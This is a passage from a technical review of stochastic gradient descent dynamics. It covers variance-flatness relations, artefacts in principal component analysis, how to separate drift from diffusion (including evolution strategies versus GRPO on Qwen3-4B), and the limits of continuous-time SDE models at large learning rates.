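Ignashin and colleagues launched 50 runs at each of three learning rates from a single point in the training of a 6.6-million-parameter transformer, with independently drawn batches, and measured the variance across runs. Along the 20 steepest directions, the variance levelled off at a value roughly independent of curvature, as expected for an OU process with noise proportional to the Hessian. These measurements don't support the paper's description of its results as consistent with the inverse relation.

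The test is also narrow, because the 20 curvatures lie between 46.5 and 55.8, a range over which F⁻⁴ would raise the variance by only 44%. Two much smaller models, with 386 and about 960 parameters, made it possible to examine flat directions too, and there the runs were still spreading apart when the experiment ended.

Their appendix explains the inverse relation differently, as "just the non-stationary effect". Runs that start from the same point have a variance of σ²(1 − e^(−2n/τ)) after n steps, which is about η²cn in a direction that has not relaxed. Across directions, the variance therefore rises with the noise, and so with the curvature, up to the directions that have relaxed. This supports the criticism of Feng and Tu more than it supports their relation.

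Other theories also give an inverse relation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) treats Feng and Tu's result as an anomaly to be explained, and *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives the relation for linear networks. *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* derives the same power, F⁻⁴, from a theory of anomalous diffusion. However, its F is the flatness of a whole solution, so the formula compares movement near different solutions, whereas Feng and Tu compared directions around a single solution.

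Part of the relation may still be real. For the cross-entropy loss and fully connected layer that Feng and Tu used, *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* finds that the noise grows faster than linearly with the curvature, and proves that the exponent, where a power law fits, lies between 1 and 2. An exponent of 1.4, for example, would give a weak inverse relation in the long run, with a stationary OU variance proportional to F^−0.8. In a short record, the variance would be proportional to h^1.4, or F^−2.8. If PCA then raised the exponent of h by 0.5, as it did in the LeNet layer, the variance would be proportional to h^1.9, or F^−3.8, close to the reported F^−4. Because 1.4 is only an illustrative value, the agreement shows only that these effects could be large enough to produce the relation.

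Feng and Tu's most reliable result is their direct measurement of the noise. At fixed weights, gradients from different batches differed less along flat components than along steep ones. This result doesn't depend on how long the weights had been moving. It supports the claim that noise is weaker in flat directions, but not the claim that the weights would stay more tightly confined there in a long run.

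The distinction matters for Feng and Tu's proposed method of reducing catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. They penalize movement away from the old solution along its leading principal components, in proportion to 1/F², where F is the flatness along each component. With 200 constrained components, a network that had learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 kept that ability while learning 2 and 3. They suggest estimating F from the weight variance, which takes little computation. This estimate may rank the directions correctly even in a short record, but the constant that converts variance into flatness would change with the length of the record.

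### Turning points and oscillations

PCA also creates patterns over time. The first two components of a free random walk trace a parabola that turns halfway through the record, so a plot of training can show a network turning back even though nothing happened at that point. The oscillations that Shinn found in smooth neural recordings have a similar origin. If the correlation between two times depends only on the interval between them, the principal components of a long record are close to sine and cosine waves, whether or not the signal oscillates.

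*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* shows how other evidence can support a turning point. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with about 2.65 million parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. They varied the number of rules in the training data from one to 32,768, and also trained with an unlimited supply. With an intermediate number of rules, the transformers first approached ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules, and later specialized in the rules they had seen.

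One study applied PCA to the outputs of all its networks together, on the same 512 input sequences. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. In this plane, the paths for intermediate numbers of rules bent towards the point representing ridge regression before heading for the specialized solution. Combining many runs helps rule out chance as the cause of the bend, because independent noise would move each run in different directions. It does less to rule out smooth motion shared by all the runs, which PCA can also turn into curves.

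Two measurements that don't use PCA support their interpretation. The loss on new rules fell and then rose again, as it should if the networks moved from a general solution to a specialized one. When this loss was lowest, the outputs of some networks were close to those of ridge regression in the full output space as well as in the plot.

### How long equilibrium takes

A longer record helps only if the process settles within a realistic time. In a quadratic valley, the flattest direction determines how long that takes. With momentum β, learning rate η and curvature h, the relaxation time is about (1 − β)/(ηh) steps. Among the 5,000 steepest directions of Kühn and Rosenow's main LeNet, the smallest curvature was about 0.005. At their learning rate of 0.0007 and momentum of 0.9, this gives a relaxation time of about 29,000 steps, longer than their record of 20,000 steps. The other 132,000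 directions were flatter still. Cancellation within an epoch limits the noise in these directions much sooner, but it doesn't speed up the return from a distant starting point.

Moving between separate minima can take far longer. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, find that the number of steps needed to escape a minimum grows exponentially with the ratio of batch size to learning rate. Ignoring factors that change more slowly, doubling the batch size squares the escape time, so 10,000 steps would become 100 million. A run can therefore look stationary after exploring only one of many regions.

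Networks made scale-invariant by normalization layers, which rescale activations, may settle faster than these estimates suggest. According to an earlier conjecture, when such a network is trained with learning rate η and weight decay λ, the distribution of its outputs stabilizes after about 1/(ηλ) steps, however flat the loss is. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 20,000 steps.

Once weight decay and gradient noise hold the weight vector at a steady length, each step rotates it by an angle of order √(ηλ). A random walk with steps of this size covers an angle of order 1 after about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is enough to explore a connected set of minima that has no restoring force along it.

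*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) proves the conjecture for the SDE model in the limit of small ηλ. The proof assumes that the minima form smooth surfaces with positive curvature across them, and that the noise can move the weights in every direction along these surfaces. Earlier proofs also required either a single basin, or isolated minima and equally strong noise in all directions. If there are several basins, the equilibrium is temporary and covers only the basin where training started, though the weights almost certainly remain there for an exponentially long time.

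The result is a limited guide to real training runs. The proof requires the learning rate to be at most the same order of magnitude as the weight decay, but in the example above the learning rate is 200 times the weight decay. The theorem also describes the distribution across many runs. A single run must last many multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps to sample that distribution, just as an OU record must last 19 relaxation times before its variance reaches, on average, 90% of the stationary variance.

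### Checks for a short record

Four checks can show whether a pattern in a training record comes from its limited length.

1. Simulate a baseline with the same number of steps and parameters, and analyse it with the same code. The noise should have the measured covariance, or at least the same effective rank, and the saved positions should have the same spacing. The batches must follow the same sampling rule too, since Ignashin and colleagues found that reshuffling strongly reduced the variance across runs from a common starting point. To test a relation between variance and curvature, give the simulated directions different curvatures but equal stationary variances. Any slope in the result is then an artefact.

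2. Put the recorded steps in random order, add them up again and repeat the analysis. This preserves the step lengths, their covariance and the total displacement, but destroys any dependence on order. For an OU process recorded over ten relaxation times, shuffling should roughly double the variance in the window, because the steps no longer counteract one another. Over a single relaxation time, it changes the variance by only about 3%, so such a record can't reveal the pull. With momentum, the shuffled blocks should be several times longer than 1/(1 − β) steps. Shuffling only within epochs keeps the cancellation between batches, so comparing it with a shuffle of the whole record can help to separate that cancellation from a pull.

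3. Repeat the run with several random seeds, starting from the same checkpoint. In a window much shorter than τ, the variance along a fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 89% of its mean from one run to the next. Averaging 20 runs reduces this to 20%. The directions should come from the Hessian or from a different run, because measuring the variance in the same record that selected the directions brings back the sorting error.

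4. Change the length of the window. The variance of a free walk grows in proportion to T, while that of an OU process levels off after many relaxation times. With reshuffled data and constant noise, it levels off after a few epochs even in flat directions. If the fitted power of the curvature changes with T, it doesn't describe the stationary distribution. Turning points allow a similar test. In a free walk with evenly spaced positions, the turn in the plane of the first two components stays at the middle of the window, so extending the record from 10,000 to 20,000 steps moves it from step 5,000 to step 10,000. A real change in the network would stay at the same training step.

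## Drift, and how to separate it from diffusion

A longer record gives slow directions time to settle, but also makes slow systematic motion visible. Neither a free random walk nor a stationary OU process has such motion. In real training, the steps often have a small nonzero average in some direction, which adds up over many steps.

### A random walk with constant drift

In the random walk with constant drift introduced earlier, every step consists of the same small displacement, of length v, plus independent noise with total variance s². After n steps, its expected squared displacement is

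v²n² + s²n

The two terms are equal after s²/v² steps. Well before this point the path looks like a free random walk, and well after it the path looks like a straight line.

In the earlier example, drift is one hundredth as long as a typical step. If both are spread evenly over a million parameters and a typical step has length 1, noise moves a single parameter by about 0.001 per step and drift moves it by 0.00001. At the crossover, after 10,000 steps, the parameter's accumulated drift equals one standard deviation of its accumulated noise, still too little to distinguish from chance. After a million steps, drift accounts for 99% of the squared distance.

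The drift also fills the first principal component. The table follows from adding a straight line to the walk before calculating its principal components.

| Record length ÷ crossover | Drift's share of squared displacement | Local diffusion exponent | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.09 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 74% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.91 | 93% |
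| 100 | 99% | 1.99 | 99% |

Drift barely changes the principal components after the first, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note for long walks. The second and fourth keep the variance of a driftless walk, and the third gains at most 10%. Even the first component's share barely changes until the record approaches the crossover, so PCA detects weak drift poorly.

### A loss that is still falling

The simplest source of drift is a loss that still slopes downhill. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss of a language model to a river valley, with steep sides and a gently falling floor. Their simplest example is

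L(x, y) = ½γx² − y

SGD increases y by η at every step, while x follows an OU process. The spread in x settles, but y keeps growing.

For more general valleys, they prove that gradient descent stays near the floor and moves along it at a pace set by the sum of the learning rates. The proof requires the floor to follow the direction of smallest curvature and to turn slowly. With noise, they also assume a straight floor and no noise along it. The expected loss is then the loss on the floor plus an excess proportional to η. (The theorem gives this excess as (η/2) tr C, but in the simple valley above the OU balance gives half as much.)

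A high learning rate therefore moves the parameters quickly along the valley while keeping the loss above its value at the valley floor. When the learning rate falls at the end of training, this excess loss quickly disappears. So a nearly flat loss curve at a high constant learning rate is poor evidence that drift has stopped.

If there is also noise along the floor, a slope g produces a drift of ηg per step, and the noise adds a total variance of η² tr C per step. Drift overtakes diffusion after tr C/g² steps, regardless of the learning rate. Doubling the batch size halves C and therefore halves this number of steps.

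Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from one checkpoint to the other.

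The dip in the middle is evidence for the steep sides but not for the river. The midpoint between two independent positions of a stationary OU process has, on average, half their excess loss, so the same dip would appear without any drift.

Wen and colleagues also propose that the valley has this shape because some tokens are easier to predict than others. In a toy model that predicts a person's name from their city, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. It is 0.5 for a city with two equally common names and about 0.02 for a city where 99% of people share one name. Learning near-certain facts would then move the parameters along the valley floor, while learning the right probabilities for uncertain tokens would happen on the steep sides.

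### Growing weights

Weight norms often grow during training, and some of this growth is outward drift. Once a classifier labels all its training examples correctly, larger outputs reduce the cross-entropy loss further, so the gradient can keep pushing the weights outward.

Diffusion also makes weights grow, however, because a random step in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the current weight vector. If w₀ is the starting vector and Δ the displacement, then

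|w₀ + Δ|² − |w₀|² = |Δ|² + 2 w₀·Δ

For a free walk, the last term is close to zero, so the squared norm grows by about the squared displacement. A larger increase means the weights moved outward systematically, and a smaller one means something, such as weight decay, pulled them inward. Wilam measured 81–89% growth in OpenCoder, but distinguishing these cases also requires the displacement over the same interval.

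### Drift made by noise

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that noise can make SGD drift steadily, and not just walk randomly, along a curve or surface of equally good minima of the loss. This can happen even though the gradient is zero everywhere on the surface and the noise averages to zero.

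A network with two weights, u and v, is a simple example. Its output is uv, its target is 1, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. The curvature across that curve is u² + v², which is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1).

Now add label noise: at each step, replace the target with 1 + z, where z is +1 or −1 at random. With e = uv − 1 − z for the error, the update is

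u → u − ηev,  v → v − ηeu

Squaring and subtracting, the terms proportional to e cancel, which leaves

u² − v² → (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²)

The factor contains e², so positive and negative errors have the same effect. Without label noise, e is zero on the curve and the weights don't move. With label noise, e² averages slightly more than 1, and the difference between u² and v² shrinks by a fraction of about η² per step. For η = 0.01, the weights move from (4, 0.25) to about (2.4, 0.42) after 10,000 steps and (1.2, 0.84) after 30,000, approaching the point of lowest curvature.

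The same thing happens in any valley whose width changes. With the loss ½a(y)x², where y runs along the floor, the slope in the y direction is ½a′(y)x². The noise keeps x fluctuating around zero, as in an OU process, so x averages to zero but x² does not. If the noise covariance is κ times the Hessian, x² averages ηκ/2, and y moves on average by

−η²κa′(y)/4

per step. This is gradient descent on the curvature, at a rate proportional to η².

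At the start of the two-weight example, the drift is about 0.0002 per step, compared with a typical step of 0.04. By the free-walk formula, the drift would overtake the noise after 40,000 steps. But the pull towards the curve limits the spread of the noise to 0.07, so the drift overtakes it after about 370 steps.

Blanc and colleagues prove a general version for networks trained with squared error and label noise. Parameters with zero training error attract SGD only if they locally minimize the average squared gradient of the network's output among all such parameters. In the example, this quantity is u² + v².

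In one experiment, the task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. After that, test error stayed high in the runs without label noise, but fell to zero in the runs with it, over a time proportional to 1/η², as expected from a drift of order η² per step.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, point out that the original analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps. Over that time the parameters move a distance of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η goes to zero. They report that Damian and colleagues (2021) joined many such stretches and proved that SGD reaches a near-stationary point of a loss with a curvature penalty, but did not prove that its path converges. Li and colleagues derive the limiting path over η⁻² steps for any noise covariance. In their result, noise across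 the surface of minima contributes drift, and noise along it adds diffusion.

The drift requires noise that persists at the minimum, so it stops if the network fits every example exactly and the labels are clean. Blanc and colleagues observe that label noise is equivalent to storing each example twice with slightly different labels, so ordinary data that no network can fit might have the same effect, but they leave this question open.

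Many valleys have both a changing width and a sloping floor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, study the loss c(y) + ½a(y)x² with gradient noise of constant variance σ² in x. The average force along the floor is

−c′(y) − (ησ²/4) a′(y)/a(y)

The second term pushes y towards wider parts of the valley. If the valley narrows as its floor descends, this push opposes the slope, and a high enough learning rate stops progress. For example, if the floor falls with slope g and the curvature grows by a factor of e over a distance ℓ, progress stops at η = 4gℓ/σ². A lower learning rate would restart progress.

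To test for this force, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 for up to 5,000 steps, then brought all runs to the same final rate. The validation losses nearly agreed when plotted against the learning rate summed over steps, as they should if the slope of the floor causes most of the drift. At the same sum, lower rates gave slightly lower losses, which they attribute to a slightly narrowing valley. But lower rates also need more steps to reach the same sum, and the extra text seen in those steps could explain the lower losses instead. The runs were short, and the force could matter more later in training.

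### Representational drift is mostly diffusion

In neuroscience, representational drift means that the neurons carrying a piece of information change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. Despite the name, the motion need not have a consistent direction. Wilam cites a theory by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) in which a trained two-layer network diffuses along directions that do not affect the loss. This diffusion is faster at higher learning rates and slower for inputs the network sees often. Ratzon and colleagues (2024) instead start from implicit regularization, the kind of directed motion that Blanc and colleagues describe.

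Wilam looked for representational drift in OpenCoder by tracking which 5% of neurons in the model's feed-forward layers responded most to each of 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for". These sets of neurons never stopped changing, although for the 16 elements where grammar fixes the next token, the model's loss at that token had generally stopped falling within the first 4% of training.

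The change slowed, whereas free diffusion predicts a steady rate of change at a constant learning rate. Over intervals of 50,000–100,000 steps, the share of neurons replaced fell from 53% to 35%, after accounting for measurement noise. The sets of neurons for common elements also did not change more slowly than those for rare ones. The release lowers the learning rate only in a phase that also changes the training data, so the predicted effect of the learning rate remains untested.

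One-way drift fits no better, since 57% of the neurons that left a set returned later, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were also outside the set at that moment. This is consistent with a random walk inside a limited region, which the weights also suggest. Wilam did find one consistent trend in Python keywords, which have different tokens at the start of a line and after an indent. The neuron sets for the two tokens became more alike during training. For the keyword "for", their overlap rose from 44% to 59% of the highest value that measurement noise allows.

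### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, give an unusually clean example of a random walk that hides learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4.02 billion parameters, by two methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses gradients to make those with above-average scores more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) need no gradients. Each step scores the model under N = 30 random perturbations of all its weights, then adds to the weights the sum of the perturbations, each multiplied by its standardized score and by α/N, with α = 0.00075.

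If the scores had nothing to do with the perturbations, this update would be pure noise. The squares of the N standardized scores add up to N, so each weight would receive noise with variance α²/N per step. In d dimensions, the expected squared distance after T steps is

α²dT/N

For T = 100, this predicts a distance of 86.8, with no fitted constants. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in a row, for 100 ES steps each, and measured its distance from the starting weights after each task.

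| ES steps | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The ES distances grow as √T and match the free walk to within 1%, even though the model was learning. On the first task, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% after 100 ES steps. GRPO reached 74.5%.

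The drift is too small for the learning to show in the distance moved. In Hoy and colleagues' formula for a linear reward, the average update has length at most α, or 0.00075, while the noise in one update has length about 8.7. The crossover therefore comes after at least d/N steps, which is at least 134 million. Over 100 steps, the drift adds up to at most 0.075.

Their explanation of the equal accuracy is less convincing. In their theory, both methods make the same useful movement, and ES adds a random walk in directions that don't affect the task. If so, the cosine between the two displacements after the first task would be 1.00/87.28, or about 0.011. They measured 0.0001, less than a hundredth of that. So either ES learned the task mostly by moving in different directions from GRPO, or much of GRPO's movement was unnecessary.

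The cosine is six times the typical value for random directions in this many dimensions, so it still contains a trace of common drift. The ES movement along GRPO's displacement, which is the cosine times the ES distance, is 0.009, 0.020, 0.033 and 0.047 after the four tasks. This movement grows somewhat faster than linearly with the number of steps, whereas a random walk's movement along a fixed direction would typically grow as the square root of the number of steps. The comparison is rough because GRPO's displacement changes direction from task to task.

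GRPO's short distances don't prove directed movement either. In a separate 79-step run, its distance levelled off within about 50 steps, which Hoy and colleagues take as a sign of targeted updates. But their learning rate decayed linearly. If it reached zero at the end of the run, a free random walk would also have covered 95% of its final squared distance by step 50.

They also ran ES for 500 steps and fitted the free-walk law separately to each group of weights. For every large weight matrix in Qwen and in a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters, the squared distance grew at a rate within 10% of the prediction. The squared distance for the normalization layers' gains instead rose quickly and then levelled off. In Llama, these gains typically reached 90% of their final squared displacement after about 130 steps, while a free walk would have needed 450.

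Hoy and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to an OU pull, but a pull alone can't explain all the Qwen gains. An OU process that starts at its centre never moves farther than the corresponding free walk, yet the gains before Qwen's feed-forward layers had a fitted rate averaging 1.55 times the prediction. Many of them must therefore have first moved towards new values. One Qwen gain vector didn't move at all in 500 steps, although ES adds noise to every weight. Rounding may have erased its updates and distorted those of other gains.

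Directions that are flat for one task can still matter for others. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%.

### Estimating the drift

The most direct method is to fit both terms of the displacement formula. Dividing the squared displacement by n gives s² + v²n, a straight line in n whose intercept measures the noise and whose slope measures the drift. For the four ES distances, this ratio falls slightly, from 76.2 to 74.8, so the fit shows no drift. Total distance is the wrong quantity for detecting drift when the noise fills billions of directions and the drift is confined to a few.

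A positive slope can also come from an OU direction that starts at a distance x₀ from its minimum. Such a direction moves at a nearly constant speed of x₀/τ until n approaches τ, and in a short record this looks the same as permanent drift. Directions that settle quickly add a constant to the squared displacement, so the fit should include a constant term or leave out the shortest intervals.

Comparing the displacements over two successive windows of w steps is more sensitive. Their expected inner product is v²w² for a walk with drift and zero for a free walk. In a stationary OU process it is negative, because the pull undoes part of the earlier movement. For a high-dimensional walk with drift, the cosine between the two displacements is about

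w/(w + s²/v²)

which reaches ½ at the crossover. For a free walk, the cosine scatters around zero by about 1/√r, where r is the effective rank of the noise. Drift therefore becomes detectable in windows of about s²/(v²√r) steps. With a crossover at 10,000 steps, that is only 10 steps if r is a million, but about 3,000 if r is 11, as estimated for LeNet.

Two precautions make this test more reliable. If the optimizer uses momentum, the windows should be separated by several times 1/(1 − β) steps, because gradients from the end of the first window otherwise carry over into the second. If training reshuffles the data every epoch, the windows should begin and end at epoch boundaries, where most of the noise has cancelled.

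Kühn and Rosenow instead wanted to measure the noise without the drift. After its loss had levelled off, their LeNet kept moving at a roughly constant velocity over the 20 epochs they recorded. They therefore subtracted the mean velocity, which depends only on the first and last positions. This removes a constant drift exactly, but it also changes a record that has no drift. In a free walk, it halves the variance and lowers the first component's share from 61% to 30%. The second component then has the same share, and the path in the plane of these two components becomes a circle instead of a parabola.

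The method is less accurate when the velocity changes. If the velocity along one direction changes by a constant amount a per step, subtracting the mean velocity leaves a curved path with variance a²T⁴/720 over T steps. Doubling T multiplies this variance by 16, while the variance of noise that cancels within each epoch doesn't grow. Kühn and Rosenow warn that beyond 20 epochs the velocity varies more, which could inflate the measured variance in flat directions.

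Repeating the run from the same checkpoint with many random seeds separates drift from diffusion without assuming constant velocity. The average path gives the drift at every step, and the scatter around it gives the diffusion. The average of R runs still contains 1/R of a single run's noise variance.

Changing the learning rate can then help identify the source of the drift. The movements in the table apply to plain SGD when the slope, noise strength and change in curvature stay roughly constant over the interval.

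| Source of movement | Distance after n steps | After halving η and doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | proportional to ηn | unchanged |
| Noise in a valley of changing width | proportional to η²n | half |
| Free diffusion | proportional to η√n | about 71% |

Another check is to train with the full gradient from the same checkpoint. Drift caused by the slope of the loss would continue, while drift caused by noise would stop once the parameters settled onto the valley floor.

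## Large learning rates and the limits of continuous-time models

Many of the formulas in the preceding sections come from continuous-time equations, which replace SGD's separate steps with continuous motion. This approximation is accurate when ηh, the learning rate times the curvature, is far below 1, but ηh is often larger than that in a real network's directions of highest curvature.

### What the SDE guarantees

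The noise in an SGD update is proportional to η. The noise term of the SDE has a coefficient of √η, and Brownian motion over one step, which lasts a time η, contributes another factor of √η, so the noise variance per step matches that of SGD. Ignashin and colleagues treat the difference between the SDE's √η and SGD's η as a mismatch, but the errors of the SDE have a different cause.

The guarantee that Li, Tai and E prove concerns averages over many runs, not single runs. Fix a time T, which SGD covers in T/η steps, and choose a smooth function g of the parameters that grows no faster than a polynomial. Then, for every step k up to T/η,

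|E g(θₖ) − E g(θ(kη))| ≤ Kη

where θ(kη) is the solution of the SDE at time kη. The constant K depends on g, T and the loss, but not on η. The proof compares the two processes one step at a time. Each step contributes an error of order η², and there are T/η of them.

This bound doesn't establish how small η has to be, since K can be enormous. It also holds only up to a fixed time, so it doesn't cover the stationary distribution. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) point out that gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent without noise, satisfies a bound of the same order, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the noise term improves the approximation. For a quadratic loss, the noise term does make the predicted stationary variance more accurate. Let c again be the variance of the gradient noise along a direction of curvature h. Gradient flow predicts a stationary variance of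 zero, which is too low by about ηc/(2h), whereas the SDE's prediction is too low by only about η²c/4.

Li, Tai and E also derive a second-order SDE, whose error shrinks as η². Its parameters descend L + (η/4)|∇L|² instead of L. This brings the average path closer to SGD's, but makes the stationary variance less accurate on a quadratic loss.

### The exact variance on a quadratic loss

The discrete update has a stationary variance of ηc/(h(2 − ηh)), as derived earlier. The OU process gives ηc/(2h), which is too small, and the second-order SDE gives ηc/(h(2 + ηh)), which is even smaller.

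| ηh | SGD variance ÷ OU variance | Second-order SDE variance ÷ OU variance | Correlation of successive positions, SGD | Correlation of successive positions, OU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.57 | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 0.51 | −0.90 | 0.15 |
| 2 | infinite | 0.50 | no stationary state | 0.14 |

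At moderate learning rates, the difference comes from the timing of the noise. In the OU process, the pull starts to shrink the noise as soon as it arrives. In SGD, each step's noise arrives all at once, and the pull acts on it only at the next step. At ηh = 0.5, for example, SGD adds a variance of η²c per step, but the OU process adds only 63% of that. SGD also keeps less of the old variance per step (25% compared with 37%), but this only partly offsets the extra noise. When ηh is above about 1.3, SGD overshoots the minimum so far that it also keeps more of the old variance than the OU process does.

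At ηh = 1, the gradient step lands exactly on the minimum, so the position is the latest noise, with variance η²c. Above 1, SGD overshoots the minimum, so successive positions are negatively correlated. No one-dimensional OU process can reproduce this, because its correlations e^(−D/τ) are always positive. Below 1, an OU process with adjusted constants matches SGD's variance and correlations exactly. At ηh = 0.5, for example, it needs a relaxation time of 1.44 steps instead of 2, and stronger noise.

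The AR(1) process needs no such adjustment and is just as easy to simulate, so it is the better baseline whenever ηh isn't small. With momentum β, the exact variance is

ηc(1 + β) / ((1 − β)h(2(1 + β) − ηh))

and the limit of stability rises from ηh = 2 to 2(1 + β).

### The edge of stability

The curvature of a network's loss changes during training, so a careful choice of η can't be relied on to keep it far from the limit. According to Schmid and Murray, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature typically increases until it reaches about 2/η and then stays close to that value. They called this the edge of stability. Under SGD, the largest curvature levels off somewhat lower.

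Lowering the learning rate therefore may not make the continuous-time equations accurate in the steepest direction, because the curvature can rise until ηh is again close to 2. At ηh = 2, SGD has no stationary distribution, but the OU process shows no sign of the instability and still has a finite stationary variance of η²c/4.

The continuous-time approximation usually breaks down in only a small share of the directions. With η = 0.1, the stability limit is at a curvature of 20, and in a direction with a curvature of 1 the OU variance is only 5% too low. In the much flatter directions that make up most of a network, the length of the record and the cancellation of noise within an epoch matter far more than this error.

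### Curvature that varies between batches

The one-parameter model of Ignashin and colleagues, which produced power-law tails earlier, also has an exact solution in discrete time. With hₖ for the curvature of batch k (mean h, variance Γ) and δₖ for the gradient noise at the minimum (variance d), the distance x from the minimum follows

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηhₖ) xₖ − ηδₖ

On average, each step multiplies the variance by (1 − ηh)² + η²Γ and adds η²d. The stationary variance is therefore

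ηd / (2h − ηh² − ηΓ)

as long as the denominator is positive. The SDE's value, ηd/(2h − ηΓ), lacks the term ηh².

For h = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.5, the SDE predicts a finite variance of 2d. In discrete SGD, however, each step multiplies the variance by 0.25 + 0.875 = 1.125, so it grows about 130,000-fold over 100 steps.

Most individual runs don't diverge, however. If the batch curvatures are Gaussian, the factor |1 − ηhₖ| has a geometric mean of about 0.57, so a parameter far from the minimum usually moves back towards it. A few extreme runs produce the growth in the average, so a researcher with 50 runs would measure an erratic variance instead of steady growth.

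Ignashin and colleagues correct the SDE by adding (∇L)² to its noise variance, which restores the missing term and gives the exact stationary variance in this model. But this adds randomness that SGD doesn't have. With full batches and ηh = 2.5, every step of gradient descent multiplies the parameter's distance from the minimum by 1.5. In the corrected SDE, the average squared distance also grows, but a typical path approaches the minimum. The correction is therefore suitable for calculating variances but not for simulating individual runs.

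Their experiment on a transformer with 6.6 million parameters, described earlier, also tested the missing term. They estimated the ratio of noise to curvature at a learning rate of 0.001 and used it to predict the variance at higher rates. At 0.001, the discrete and SDE predictions agreed to within 3%. At 0.01, the SDE's prediction was about 23% below the measured variance. The discrete formula had a median error of less than 10% across the three rates. At the highest rate, ηh was between 0.47 and 0.56 in the 20 directions. For these values, the discrete formula implies that the SDE's prediction should be 23–28% too low if curvature noise is small.

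The gap is large enough to be good evidence for the finite-step term. This evidence depends on averaging over directions, because a variance estimated from 50 runs along a single direction has a standard error of about 20%. However, Ignashin and colleagues measured the curvature noise on batches of 4 but trained on batches of 32, which would overstate Γ, though Γ enters both predictions in the same way. They also stopped training at a validation loss of 6.63, equivalent to guessing among about 760 equally likely tokens, so the result may not carry over to a well-trained model.

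The researchers computed the full Hessian for their two smaller models. One was a classifier of handwritten digits, from which they launched 1,000 runs, and the other was a transformer that learned to shift each letter of a text by one place in the alphabet. The largest curvatures in the two models were about 6 and 217, but most were close to zero. The theory predicted how the variance differed between steep directions, where it levelled off, and flat ones, where it kept growing, but it did not predict the overall scale of the variance.

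These experiments don't distinguish discrete SGD from the SDE, because an OU process shows the same contrast when its flat directions have not yet relaxed.

### Equations for the mean and the spread

Schmid and Murray keep the finite-step terms in continuous time by describing many runs at once. Let m be the mean of the parameters across runs and Σ their covariance. Their equations are

𝒟m = −∇[L(m) + ½ tr(ΣH(m))]

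𝒟Σ = −(ΣH + HΣ) + η⟨HₖΣHₖ⟩ + ηC + …

where Hₖ is the Hessian of batch k, the angle brackets average over batches, and the gradient in the first equation treats Σ as fixed. The symbol 𝒟 stands for d/dt + (η/2) d²/dt². The second derivative comes from the Taylor expansion of a step of finite length. The dots stand for a term that depends on how the gradient noise varies together with the third derivatives of the loss.

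The expression in the first equation is the loss averaged over a cloud of runs around m. The cloud has a higher average loss where the valley is narrow, so the mean moves towards lower curvature. Noise causes the same drift in a valley of changing width.

Along a single direction, if all batches have the same curvature, the second equation becomes

𝒟σ² = −h(2 − ηh)σ² + ηc

Its stationary solution is the exact variance ηc/(h(2 − ηh)), and it becomes unstable at h = 2/η. On a quadratic loss, the equation for the mean predicts decay at every learning rate, but the true mean diverges when h > 2/η. The instability appears in these equations only if the runs differ from one another, through noise or different starting points.

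Variation in curvature between batches lowers the threshold to

h = 2 / (η(1 + Γ/h²))

which is the condition that Ignashin and colleagues derive, written in another way. If Γ is a quarter of h², the threshold falls by 20%, to 1.6/η. Schmid and Murray tested the formula in a network with 545 parameters. They displaced the parameters slightly along the steepest direction and measured how much one SGD step changed the displacement. The formula captured the reduction at small batch sizes, and the term with third derivatives changed the prediction by less than 1%. As in the one-parameter example, the threshold applies to the variance. Typical runs can remain bounded up to a curvature about as far above 2/η as this threshold is below it.

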